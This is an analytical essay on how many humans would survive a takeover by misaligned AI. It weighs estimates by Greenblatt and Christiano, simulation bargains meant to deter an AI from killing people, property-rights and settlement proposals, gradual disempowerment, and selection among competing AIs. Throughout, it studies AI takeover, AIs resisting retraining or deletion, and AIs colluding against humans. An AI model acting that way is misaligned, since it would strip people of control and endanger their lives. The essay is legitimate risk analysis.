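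For the AI, the biggest drawback of keeping humans alive is probably delay. If it has to keep Earth habitable, it can't build its first factories quite as fast, so its probes leave for other galaxies later. Greenblatt thinks the delay would be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three more galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. That is one in five billion of the galaxies the AI could otherwise reach. If aliens are expanding towards us, the loss could be as high as one in a hundred million a year.

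The AI could also move people off Earth. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tons and normally houses seven people, or 60 tons per person. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) assumes that an AI could manage with 10 tons per person. A habitat for everyone would then weigh about 100 billion tons, or about one 60-billionth of Earth's mass.

| Way of sparing people | What the AI gives up | Share given up |
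|---|---|---|
| Leave Earth its sunlight | Output of the Sun | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ |
| Expand a month later, no aliens nearby | Reachable galaxies | 1.7×10⁻¹¹ |
| Expand a month later, aliens approaching | Reachable resources | Up to 8×10⁻¹⁰ |
| House everyone in space | Easily available solid material in the inner solar system | About 10⁻¹¹ |
| Keep people only as software | Long-run resources | About 10⁻¹² |

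These shares are not directly comparable, because half a billionth of one star's light is trivial next to the galaxies lost in a month. The figure for software is Greenblatt's guess, and whether people would consider life as software to be survival depends on whether they agreed to it.

Preserving Earth would take more resources than preserving its people, at least early on. Turchin estimates that the planet holds about half of the solid material an AI could easily get in the inner solar system. An AI in a hurry to build a vast number of solar panels might have a strong reason to use it. Lifting that material against Earth's gravity takes a lot of energy, so the AI would probably mine asteroids first. Still, an AI willing to save humans wouldn't necessarily leave them their planet, and it might let the oceans boil while keeping people in a shelter.

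### When a tiny motive would be enough

Christiano and Greenblatt's case depends on the AI wanting to spare humans enough to give up the resources that would take. Both the wish and the amount of resources are very small, but people discussing the case often don't specify how small the amount is, which determines how much the AI would have to care.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that values each star it controls at 1,000 points and loses 1 point for every human it kills. Killing 8 billion people would then be as bad, for this AI, as losing 8 million stars. A year's delay would lose it three galaxies, or roughly 300 billion stars, so it would wait only about 14 minutes to avoid killing everyone. It would spare people if that only meant giving up sunlight and building material, but not if it meant a month's delay.

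Greenblatt and Christiano have in mind an AI that gives a fixed share of everything to its minor interests, as a person might give a fixed percentage of income to charity. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 15 galaxies, and an AI willing to give up that much for humans could easily give up the month. I think the dispute is more about whether an AI's concern for humans would grow with its resources in this way than about how much it would have to give up, which both sides agree is a very small fraction of the total.

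Greenblatt lists several cases in which a small motive would fail. One is that the AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 1 percent less for each year of delay, it would lose about 0.08 percent of the total value by waiting a month. That is more than 800,000 times a billionth of that value, so even an AI far more patient than most humans might refuse to wait. But an impatient AI also has less reason to start a long and risky takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

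The AI might also neglect to keep humans alive. Human organisations are bad at pursuing minor aims that take few resources but have nothing to do with their main work, and an AI in the middle of a huge building programme might be too. Rivalry is another danger, because an AI that pauses for humans could lose everything to one that doesn't. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A dominant AI has no rivals, so humans might be safer under it in this respect.

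### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt makes numerical estimates based on these considerations, in what he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He assumes that one or more misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and that no human group controls them. Extinction means every human dies within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people as dead if the AI changes them into somebody very different without their consent. People who agree to continue as software count as alive.

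Starting with industrial expansion, he thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because somebody else would reward it. He gives such a motive a 20 percent chance of failing for the reasons just described. The chance of a motive that works is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly 70 percent.

There is also perhaps a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of everything the AI cares about. Such a motive would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20 to 15 percent, which raises the chance of a working motive to 72 percent. That chance rises a little further because the AI might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance of extinction.

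The other two causes matter less for extinction.

| Cause | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or changed | 8% | 4% |
| Taking and keeping power | Kills 25% of people on average | 5% |

The figures for taking and keeping power apply only if industrial expansion does not cause extinction. If the three causes are independent, humanity avoids extinction with a probability of 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 percent. Greenblatt rounds the chance of extinction to 25 percent. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds 26 points. In total, he expects about 50 percent of currently living people to die, on average.

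The result depends mostly on the 85 percent. The same reader who proposed the example with the stars gives no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance that an AI would care even a little. Suppose the chance is 15 percent, and expansion kills everyone whenever the AI has no motive to prevent it. Extinction from expansion is then 85 percent likely, and the total chance of extinction is about 86 percent. By comparison, doubling the chance that a hostile AI exterminates humanity, from 4 to 8 percent, adds only about three points. The average share of people killed also depends on how violent the takeover is. If the takeover killed half of all people instead of a quarter, that average would rise from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

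Greenblatt defends the 85 percent least. He lists possible sources of the motive but, because he ran out of time, leaves the details to other people's discussions. The 25 percent estimate is useful for showing how its parts combine, but it isn't a measurement.

Christiano's view is similar, though he reaches it less formally. He puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50 percent. He can imagine arguments that would lower the chance of an AI caring slightly about humans to 50 percent, but not to 10 percent. An AI's preferences about the civilisation that created it would form in a messy way, and he knows of no plausible model of AI psychology that makes complete indifference nearly certain.

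### Why slight caring might not save anyone

Soares and Yudkowsky doubt the 85 percent figure and also deny that such a motive would have the effect Greenblatt's argument requires. They explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

An AI that liked having humans around might still edit them to suit its other preferences. Many people want to preserve nature, but they might remove the parasites that eat animals alive if they had the technology. Soares told Christiano that he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. He expects such an AI to build an optimised imitation of them, which he doesn't count as survival.

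Even a clear goal can be interpreted in many ways. Suppose the AI wants free people to get what they want, and devotes a billionth of the universe to this. It might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might put everyone's mind on a small computer and leave them alone, where the first person to master the system becomes a permanent dictator. Or it might decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because there are so many of them. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these outcomes as examples rather than predictions, to show that only a few of the ways an AI could care about humans would be good for them.

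That argument seems right about whether the future would be good, but it is less convincing as a case that everyone would die, because people stay alive in several of the examples, sometimes in miserable conditions. The disagreement with Greenblatt is also partly about definitions, since he too counts forced changes to people's minds as death. He would need to explain why the AI's other preferences would leave the people it spares largely unchanged.

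Greenblatt's reader also argues that if developers managed to train an AI to have a lasting concern for real human beings, they would have solved most of the alignment problem, and the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. So the AIs that do take over are disproportionately those in which the attempt failed. This lowers the odds that a dominant AI would care about humans, though perhaps not by as much as the reader thinks, because an AI could care about humans somewhat and still want power more.

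Another critic of the notes expects a sharper split, with either few deaths or nearly total extinction. People would resist as the oceans heated up, and the AI would then have reason to wipe them out. Societies also tend to hold up under attack until their defences fail, and then collapse quickly, as when an army's defeat exposes civilians to massacre. The critic compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

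This critic gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a few survivors kept as if in a zoo, an 8 percent chance of a death toll between 1 and 99 percent, and a 63 percent chance of a lower toll. These figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. Given a takeover, the critic expects 89 percent of people to die. That number seems to come from counting all of the first two outcomes as takeovers and none of the third. If half of people die in the second outcome, the average toll across the first two is (29 + 4) / 37, or 89 percent. But this leaves out takeovers that nearly everyone survives. If those made up even 10 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to about 70 percent.

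The point about resistance is still a good one, and Greenblatt's breakdown doesn't handle it well. An AI that means to kill nobody could start a building programme that provokes a war. Resistance matters less if the AI is already too strong to be threatened by it, or so persuasive that people move into its shelters willingly.

### The chance that it is all a test

An AI that doesn't care about humans might still spare them if it suspects somebody is watching. According to Turchin, Rolf Nelson proposed a way to create this suspicion in 2007. Nelson promised that if humanity ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed their simulated humans. A real hostile AI could then never be sure it wasn't one of the simulations.

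Matolcsi replaces the threat with a reward. Suppose humans elsewhere, or in some other course of history, build an aligned AI and settle much of the universe. They run a great many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of them, the humans watch what it does. If it leaves people alone and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the humans give it ten planets in the real universe. Otherwise they give it, at most, a computer to run on.

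An AI that has just taken over doesn't know whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing humans, it gains ten planets if it is in one and loses one planet if it isn't. An AI that wants as many planets as possible should therefore spare them if the chance of being in a simulation is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. The humans could offer more if the AI also worried about delay. Matolcsi thinks they could give one part in ten million of their resources, which is more than the AI would lose from even a year's delay.

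As the AI grows and explores space, it becomes less likely that anyone would simulate all of it, so its reason to be merciful weakens. Matolcsi therefore requires it to bind itself while it is still young and uncertain. Turchin notes that a young AI is also the most dangerous to humans, because it needs their resources more and they are a greater threat to it. If the AI took the test seriously, the test would therefore apply at about the time when humans are most at risk.

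This could fail in many ways. The AI might think it absurd to give up a real planet for an imaginary one. It might see so many possible reasons why someone would simulate it that it can't guess what they want. It might want something so terrible that decent humans would refuse to provide it. And if it needs to kill people to win, it will probably do so anyway, because losing the war would be worse for it than losing part of a reward.

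Several commenters raise the deeper problem that nobody today can bind the humans of the distant future, who would be safe by then and might prefer to spend the planets on something else. One compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend a future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi answers that a child who solemnly vowed to spend only a tiny fraction of that fortune on toys would usually keep the vow, and that he asks no more of future humans. Another commenter adds that a young AI couldn't know whether future humans would keep the promise, but would put the chance at 50 percent and still want the deal.

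After a victory, the AI could also run its own simulations, in which young AIs that kill humans get the reward. Its younger self would then have to weigh the humans' simulations against the AI's. Matolcsi thinks humans would offer the larger reward, because some people would give far more than one planet to save Earth, while an AI that cares only about how many planets it gets would not.

Soares objects that the merciful humans might be too rare. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches. If our branch is heading for disaster, it might take 75 lucky coin flips to reach one where the same people survive. The survivors would then be only one part in 2⁷⁵, or about 4×10²², and couldn't get the losers a single star even if they offered everything they had. Matolcsi replies that small accidents over a few decades can change who is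 born, so the odds can't be that bad. He also sees no reason to count only branches that split off recently, since any civilisation much like ours could make the offer.

An AI that expects to trade with alien civilisations might keep humans alive, or store copies of them, because some aliens might want them. Those aliens would have to care about humans in particular, because aliens who merely like happy creatures could use the same resources to create a trillion of their own.

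One rough calculation gives the AI a 10 percent chance of being in a simulation and a 10 percent chance of meeting aliens. In each case, there is a 10 percent chance that sparing humans would save it from destruction. Killing them therefore adds about 2 percentage points to the AI's risk of being destroyed. If sparing humans takes a billionth of the AI's resources, doing so would be worthwhile even if the 2 percent estimate were 10,000 times too high.

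All four inputs are guesses, though, and someone else could invent equally small chances that point the other way, such as that the simulators might reward ruthless AIs. Turchin answers that an AI that spares humans can still kill them later, while one that kills them can't undo it. That is a decent reason for an uncertain AI to wait, but it doesn't protect humans once the AI has decided. Turchin puts the chance that his message would make a dangerous AI safer at about 1 percent.

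### Trading with people or robbing them

Humans might also survive because they are useful. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible, a stock example in this field. The AI needs zinc, which it can either buy or steal from the humans who have it.

An AI does better to buy from humans than to steal from them if they can punish theft and the punishing would harm them less than the theft. Humans can't punish a dominant AI, and it has no rivals whose territory they could flee to. Thompson argues that such an AI still has a stake in everything humans will ever produce. If it takes all the zinc today, people have no reason to mine more tomorrow, so it may prefer to take a share each year, like a king who taxes his peasants instead of plundering them.

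Let S be what the AI gets from taking everything in the first year, s what it can take in each later year from people it has ruined, and T what it gets each year from a tax. The AI multiplies the value of next year's zinc by δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience. It prefers the tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

For example, suppose the AI can take 100 tons now and 10 a year afterwards, or collect 40 a year in taxes. The tax is better if δ is at least 60/90, or two thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

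In the bleakest version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and offer to mine more if the AI pays in advance. The AI agrees if the later delivery, discounted for its impatience, is worth more to it than ignoring humans. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is short-sighted.

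The model also depends on an unlisted fourth condition, that the AI can't get its zinc more efficiently without humans. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that even if the AI is better at mining, its attention is worth more elsewhere, so it should leave the mining to people. Yudkowsky replies that the theory assumes that the workers exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, he and Soares argue that people are almost never the most efficient way to get anything a superintelligence might want.

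Thompson's equation shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI can also build machines that produce 60 tons a year on the same land, for a single payment worth 100 tons. It could rob people of 100 tons in the first year, spend all of it on the machines, and then collect 60 tons every year. Taxes would bring in 40 tons a year from the start. By the end of the third year both plans have yielded 120 tons, and from then on the machines are ahead. Patience protects people in Thompson's model because a patient AI prefers taxing them to robbing them. With these numbers, any AI that patient would also prefer robbing them to build the machines over taxing them.

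The model is therefore most useful for the period just after a takeover, when an AI might depend on human workers and have no good replacement for them. It might explain why the AI would treat some people well. Under the model, though, the AI has no reason to look after people who can't work, and its reason to look after everyone else weakens as robots improve.

### An AI that does what people tell it

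Greenblatt's estimate leaves out AIs that obey a human group. If one of these becomes dominant, the danger from industrial expansion is probably much smaller. Its owners also live on Earth, at least at first, and most people care enough about others to give up a billionth of their wealth to save them. A reader commenting on *on eating the sun*, a LessWrong post about dismantling the Sun for its energy and materials, thinks doing so would take something like a fanatical dictatorship. The reader expects that even a vaguely democratic government would never allow it, because most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies and having children there.

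The other causes of death remain. A government with an obedient AI might still kill millions to disarm a nuclear rival. A small group could also have far more specific hatreds than a paperclip maker. Past tyrants needed farmers, soldiers and officials, which limited how many people they could kill. A group whose machines do all the work and fighting doesn't need anyone else, so the people outside it would depend entirely on its goodwill.

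Good intentions might not be enough either, if the AI follows a moral theory too literally. Turchin points out that even a benevolent AI could be in a hurry, for instance to fit as many worthwhile computations as possible into the life of the universe. Losing three galaxies a year to spare one planet would mean giving up many happy lives. An AI that only added up welfare might therefore decide to take Earth apart and offer its inhabitants a place in a computer. It would then have to decide what to do with people who refused.

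## What many competing AIs would do to humans

If several AIs shared power after a takeoff, humans would not depend on the goodwill of just one. An AI that wanted to take Earth apart might face others with reasons to stop it. But humans would also depend on how the AIs treated one another. A war between AIs could kill everyone even if none of them wanted humans dead, and an AI that used some of its resources to look after people might lose power to one that didn't.

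### Safety in numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who modelled the race between a first AI's attack and a second AI's defence, hope that no AI wins it. They imagine that each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them should be on humanity's side. Humans might also form coalitions with AIs that have other aims, as small states gain influence through alliances.

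This reasoning works best if the AIs turn out differently from one another. If each of 20 AIs independently has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one is, but that falls to 10 percent if all 20 are copies of one model.

AIs that check one another's work have the same problem. If five independent reviewers each miss one in ten dangerous flaws, only one flaw in 100,000 gets past all five. If the reviewers are copies that miss the same flaws, one in ten gets past them all. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that such a failure is hard to notice because the reviewers all agree and the system seems to be working well.

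Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, so their preference for many AIs also depends on such wars being rare. Their 10 percent figure gives a rough idea of how rare. Suppose a many-AI world is safe except for a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills everyone. Humanity's chance of having survived stays above 10 percent for about 229 years, or about 45 years if the yearly chance of war is 5 percent. Over longer periods, a gamble on a single AI would have been safer, unless the AIs found a way to make war less likely.

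Close monitoring between rivals could even make war more likely. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation for any attack. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. Everyone dies, whether the system retaliates automatically or a human officer acts on the false report. Better detectors would help, but the standoff itself is also dangerous.

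### Whether AIs would respect human property

Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether AIs share human values and more about whether they obey the law. While AIs are about as capable as humans, he wants them to be good business partners who settle disputes peacefully. Once AIs are far more capable than humans, he expects humans to be like pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices and protection from thieves, and they don't need to share the locals' values. In a very rich economy of AIs, even modest savings could support humans in comfort.

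His condition is that AIs keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans. This arrangement might not last. AIs that make thousands of deals a second could find human courts useless and set up their own system, which humans would be too slow to use. They could then let the shared law decay without endangering their own property.

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why AIs might want to stay in the property system they share with humans. Private and state property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution, defeat Alaska in a war and take it. Assadi thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because no owner would feel safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. Production collapsed after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops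 between 1918 and 1921, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. Assadi expects AIs that own property to reason the same way about robbing humans.

He also discusses the fear of being next in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview. This fear could be strong in an AI that expects newer models to outclass it, because if its generation robs humans for being obsolete, the next generation might rob it for the same reason.

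The more humans own, the more tempting it is for the AIs to steal it. If humans own 1 percent of all wealth, the AIs gain about 1 percent by taking it, so the theft is not worthwhile if it has more than a 2 percent chance of ruining confidence and halving everyone's wealth. If humans own half of all wealth, the theft doubles what the AIs own, so they would break even if it were certain to halve everyone's wealth. The most dangerous time is therefore probably early, when humans still own much of the world but can no longer defend it.

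Assadi's argument fails if one AI dominates, because that AI would have no other owners to frighten. He gives a software-driven intelligence explosion only a 5 to 10 percent chance and expects AIs to join the economy gradually. The argument also fails if AIs can rob humans together and credibly promise one another to stop there. Assadi doubts they could, because AIs would still have secrets and reasons to break promises, and one of them might hide a back door in a machine they built to enforce the deal.

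But AIs may not need perfect coordination to follow a rule as simple as "only AIs can own property", since every AI would know which side it was on. Assadi answers that most natural dividing lines between groups never lead to war. If humans and AIs work together in many rival organisations, neither side has much reason to unite against the other. He thinks denying AIs rights would make such a split more likely by giving them a common grievance.

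History gives some support to both sides. Colonial powers took land from weaker peoples and sold them opium, although the colonisers had ordinary human morals. Assadi points out that conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. The United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and drove them from their land, but he thinks this hurt Americans too, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers. Tasmania is the clearest case he finds in which taking everything made sense for the conquerors. Europeans killed many of the inhabitants and sent the survivors to a penal colony.

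He concludes that humans are in more danger if a powerful and separate society of AIs appears suddenly than if AIs join human society gradually. That seems right, but the Cherokee case isn't very reassuring. If Assadi is correct, the Cherokee lost their land even though removing them was against the interests of the people who did it.

Property rights would also do little for people who live on wages and have no savings. Once machines did all the work, these people would lose their wages and have no wealth for the law to protect.

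### Bargaining with misaligned AIs

AIs have no property rights today, and Salib and Goldstein (2026) think this makes conflict more likely. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib describes a company-owned AI whose goals only partly overlap with human goals. An AI is worth more to the company the more closely it does what the company wants, so the company has a reason to retrain or delete this one, and the AI has a reason to prevent that.

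*AI Rights for Human Safety* treats conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. For example, suppose peace is worth 60 to each side and open war is worth 20 to each. A successful surprise attack is worth 80 to the attacker and nothing to the victim. Each side then gets 20 more by attacking, whether the other attacks or not. Both therefore attack and get 20, although both could have had 60 by staying peaceful.

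Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and either side would lose that trade by attacking. If this raises the value of peace from 60 to 90, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But attacking is still better than staying peaceful and being attacked, so with these numbers each side should stay peaceful only if it is at least two thirds sure that the other will. A long record of small, successful trades might provide that confidence. Assadi notes that the proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. If machines eventually do everything more cheaply, the value of peace in the example falls back towards 60, which weakens the incentive to keep it.

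Even an AI that wants nothing from humans might prefer a settlement to a war, because a war destroys things that both sides want. People disagree about how good a settlement humans could get. An AI has no selfish reason to give them more than it would lose by fighting them. If a war would use up 0.01 percent of its resources, a selfish AI would give humans at most 0.01 percent of those resources to avoid it.

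Early in a takeoff, a 0.01 percent share would be far too little. Even if 8 billion people lived as densely as the people of Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would need roughly 4 percent of the world's land for housing alone, and farms now cover about a third of it. A settlement on these terms might save only a small part of humanity. Later, the same share could be enormous, since 0.01 percent of the Sun's output is nearly 2 billion times the energy humanity uses today.

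Humans would therefore do better to accept a small share of future wealth than a small share of what exists now. But they would have to trust the AI to pay when they could no longer punish it. They could build a device that would destroy valuable infrastructure if the AI broke its promise, but an AI that kept growing might eventually disable the device or stop needing the infrastructure.

Both sides have a reason to make a deal because war is wasteful, but I think the case for a settlement is weakest on why the stronger side would keep it. One supporter of faster AI development, who thinks negotiation is more likely than war, still puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 percent.

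### How institutions could stop needing people

Humans might also lose control without any AI attacking them or scheming against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight and obey. If AI replaces people in all these roles, institutions can prosper without looking after people, and votes and purchases lose much of their influence too.

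In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Companies pay workers, who spend the money on things they want, so companies make those things. If machines replace the workers, most people lose the income that lets them influence what the economy produces.

Governments would also need their citizens less if AI companies paid most of the tax. A general strike could quickly bankrupt a state that gets 80% of its tax from workers, but a state that gets 95% from AI companies would lose at most 5% and could ignore the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. With AI surveillance and automated weapons, a government could also stop protests before they grew.

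Culture could change in the same way. In the past, an ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it tended to disappear with them. If AIs can spread and sustain ideas by themselves, an ideology could survive the death of all its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than today but would control an ever smaller share of the economy. In the absolute case, they might be unable to afford food or land because AIs outbid them. This could happen even if their incomes rose. If a family's income doubles while land becomes ten times as expensive, it can buy only a fifth as much land.

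Governments could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. This would keep people fed, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that institutions would reliably correct one another when all of them need people less.

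Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. The account's feedback loops all make things worse, and none slows the process down. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of losing work to AI could likewise lead to strikes, bans or new political movements long before machines can do every job. The spread of AI might then slow, reverse in some countries, or cause serious social conflict.

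Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but they might do so too late. Strikes and refusals to obey work only while employers and governments need people, so a movement that could succeed in one decade might be powerless in the next. Countries that restrict AI might also fall behind those that don't. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to think it would stop.

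The evidence that people are handing over decisions is still patchy. Gradient Institute (2025) reported that organisations were starting to use AI agents for complex tasks with very little human supervision. Kulveit and colleagues point to the use of AI in hiring and to a growing number of people who call AI models close friends. The shift is well advanced in software, where Anthropic says AI now writes most of its code, but writing code is different from deciding what to build. Kulveit and colleagues would rather measure how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

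Agents that work side by side can already produce results nobody chose. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, describes how this can happen in a company's computer systems. One agent changes a service, which disturbs a second service, whose own agent reacts and disturbs a third. Each agent behaves sensibly, judging by its log, but the system fails. Because the failure is accidental, we can learn little from it about whether agents with different owners would strike good bargains or collude against humans.

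### Production that nobody controls

Critch imagines a similar chain of sensible decisions that ends in extinction. Companies buy software that helps managers make profitable decisions, and it soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that refuse it fall behind. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, faster than regulators can follow. Goods become so cheap that nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered harm.

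By the time people realise that the firms no longer serve them, the factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The firms keep expanding and gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch tells the story several times, changing who does what. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with their customers. The ending is the same because firms compete, and one that holds back from automating loses customers to another. Critch therefore wants both AIs that strongly prefer not to push humans aside and rules that reduce the pressure to compete.

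In the fastest version, automated organisations build 100,000 free homes a day by the end of the first year. They also give cars and yachts to homeowners who might object to falling house prices. The giveaways are one of the more believable details, since a government would find it hard to shut down an industry that gives its voters houses.

One commenter thinks the stories assume too much efficiency, because large companies can survive for a long time without adopting the best methods, and customers might turn against automated firms. Another argues that the main danger still comes from the goals of individual AIs, and that Critch's approach distracts from it.

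The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests. An AI that faithfully served its firm's owners would warn them that the oxygen was running out, which would kill them too. Each firm might still carry on, because it would keep all the profit from its production but suffer only a small part of the damage, as with ordinary pollution. But governments do regulate pollution, and faithful AIs should make it easier to agree on such rules. In Critch's stories, the firms' real goals are hidden in networks trained for productivity, and regulators also fail. Extinction seems much less likely if only one of these failures occurs.

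### Selection among AIs

A more pessimistic argument, which people have debated on LessWrong, grants the optimists a great deal. The takeoff is fairly smooth, the early AIs are reasonably kind, good defences stop sudden attacks, and an agreement protects Earth. Most biological humans still die out within about 10 to 80 years, or have to turn themselves into something very different to keep up. The argument has five steps:

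1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
2. At least one lineage of minds tries to expand as fast as it can.
3. The unclaimed resources of the solar system run out.
4. No common authority can restrain the expansion.
5. The lineages that are best at taking resources replace the rest, and concern for humans doesn't help them do this.

A small minority of AIs could come to dominate if it grew faster than the rest. Suppose one lineage starts with a millionth of all AI industry and doubles every month, while the rest doubles every two months. The fast lineage catches up with all the others combined after 40 months. If AI industry starts at today's world energy use, its total use equals the Sun's entire output after about 64 months, and the fast lineage then accounts for more than 99.9 percent of it.

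Each copy of a mind needs a chip to run on, so a lineage can expand only if it buys, builds or seizes hardware. Others could slow it down by controlling the supply of chips, but this requires some of the authority that is missing under the argument's assumptions.

A lineage of AIs could also expand quickly and still care about people. A patient AI might gather resources as fast as its rivals and use them for other aims later. Selection for fast expansion works against kindness only if kindness slows an AI down. But people need food and a habitable planet during the expansion, so helping them would probably slow an AI down a little.

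Scarcity might be less deadly than the argument suggests. Hanson calls the present a "dream time" because wealth has grown faster than population, and people can spend money on many things that don't help them compete. That surplus could disappear once every resource has an owner. But if territory is much easier to defend than to attack, a small, slow-growing power might survive indefinitely. In that case, humans and their allies would keep Earth but lose most of the universe.

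The AIs might also see where competition was leading and agree to stop it. I think this is the best reply, because superintelligent AIs should be able to recognise an outcome that nearly all of them would dislike. But they would have to agree before selection had removed the ones that cared about humans. That could happen quickly, since AIs that think much faster than people could go through many generations in a single year.

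Selection also needs differences that pass from one generation to the next. Software, unlike living things, can copy itself exactly, so an AI could check its successors for unwanted changes. This would protect its goals from copying errors, but it wouldn't stop a rival with different goals from growing faster.

How fast selection works depends on how much sparing humans slows an AI's growth. If it lowers the AI's annual growth rate by 1 percentage point, the AI's size relative to a rival that ignores humans halves in about 69 years, or in about 7 years if the reduction is 10 points. The halving time in years is about 0.69 divided by the reduction in the annual growth rate, written as a decimal.

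These figures assume that what an AI gives humans grows in proportion to its size. But humans need a roughly fixed amount of land and energy, which is a tiny share of what the solar system can provide. Suppose an AI doubles in size every year and loses 1 percent to human needs in the first year. It loses half a percent in the second year and a quarter of a percent in the third, and it never falls more than about 2 percent behind its rival. Selection against kindness is therefore strongest early on, while AIs still depend heavily on Earth, and later becomes very weak unless the AIs keep giving humans more.

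Enforcement can remove the advantage of harming humans even when sparing them takes more resources as an AI grows. Suppose sparing humans uses 1 percent of an AI's resources each year, and other AIs punish anyone who harms humans. If an offender has a 5 percent chance each year of losing a quarter of its resources, it loses an average of 1.25 percent a year, more than the 1 percent it saves. If sparing humans uses 10 percent a year, the chance of the same punishment has to exceed 40 percent. The AIs could also agree to share the burden equally, so that none falls behind.

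Policing an agreement among AIs takes resources, so an AI that leaves the policing to others grows faster than those that do it. A lasting agreement would have to make every member contribute to policing it. Competition creates a similar problem if AIs obey human owners, because owners who ignore everyone else's welfare could outgrow the more generous ones.

An authority that could police every AI in the solar system would be close to a singleton. Some people who take the selection argument seriously would still rather go without one and deal with problems as they arise. One of them compares the present with 1712, when early steam engines were in use. Somebody who saw their importance might have foreseen trains and factories, but not nuclear weapons or the Internet, and a detailed plan for a safe future would certainly have failed. This writer also fears that centralising power today would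 give it to cruel and unwise people, and that nobody could take it back.

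## How much human information exists and how much an AI can take in

An AI could copy nearly everything people have published long before it controlled anything, because text takes up very little space. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, mentions Kim Peek, an American savant who knew 12,000 books by heart, and puts their text at about 6 gigabytes, or half a megabyte a book. If the world has 100 million different books, their text adds up to 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard disks. (A terabyte is 10¹² bytes. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes, an exabyte a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte a thousand exabytes.)

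The internet and private data take up far more space, mostly because they include photographs and video. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) cites an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025. Every digital record, public or private, has to fit within that, so the average is at most 2 terabytes per living person. Some of the space is empty, and much of the rest holds duplicates. Access is a harder problem for an AI than the amount of data, because companies and governments keep messages and medical records behind passwords, but a dominant AI would control the servers that store them.

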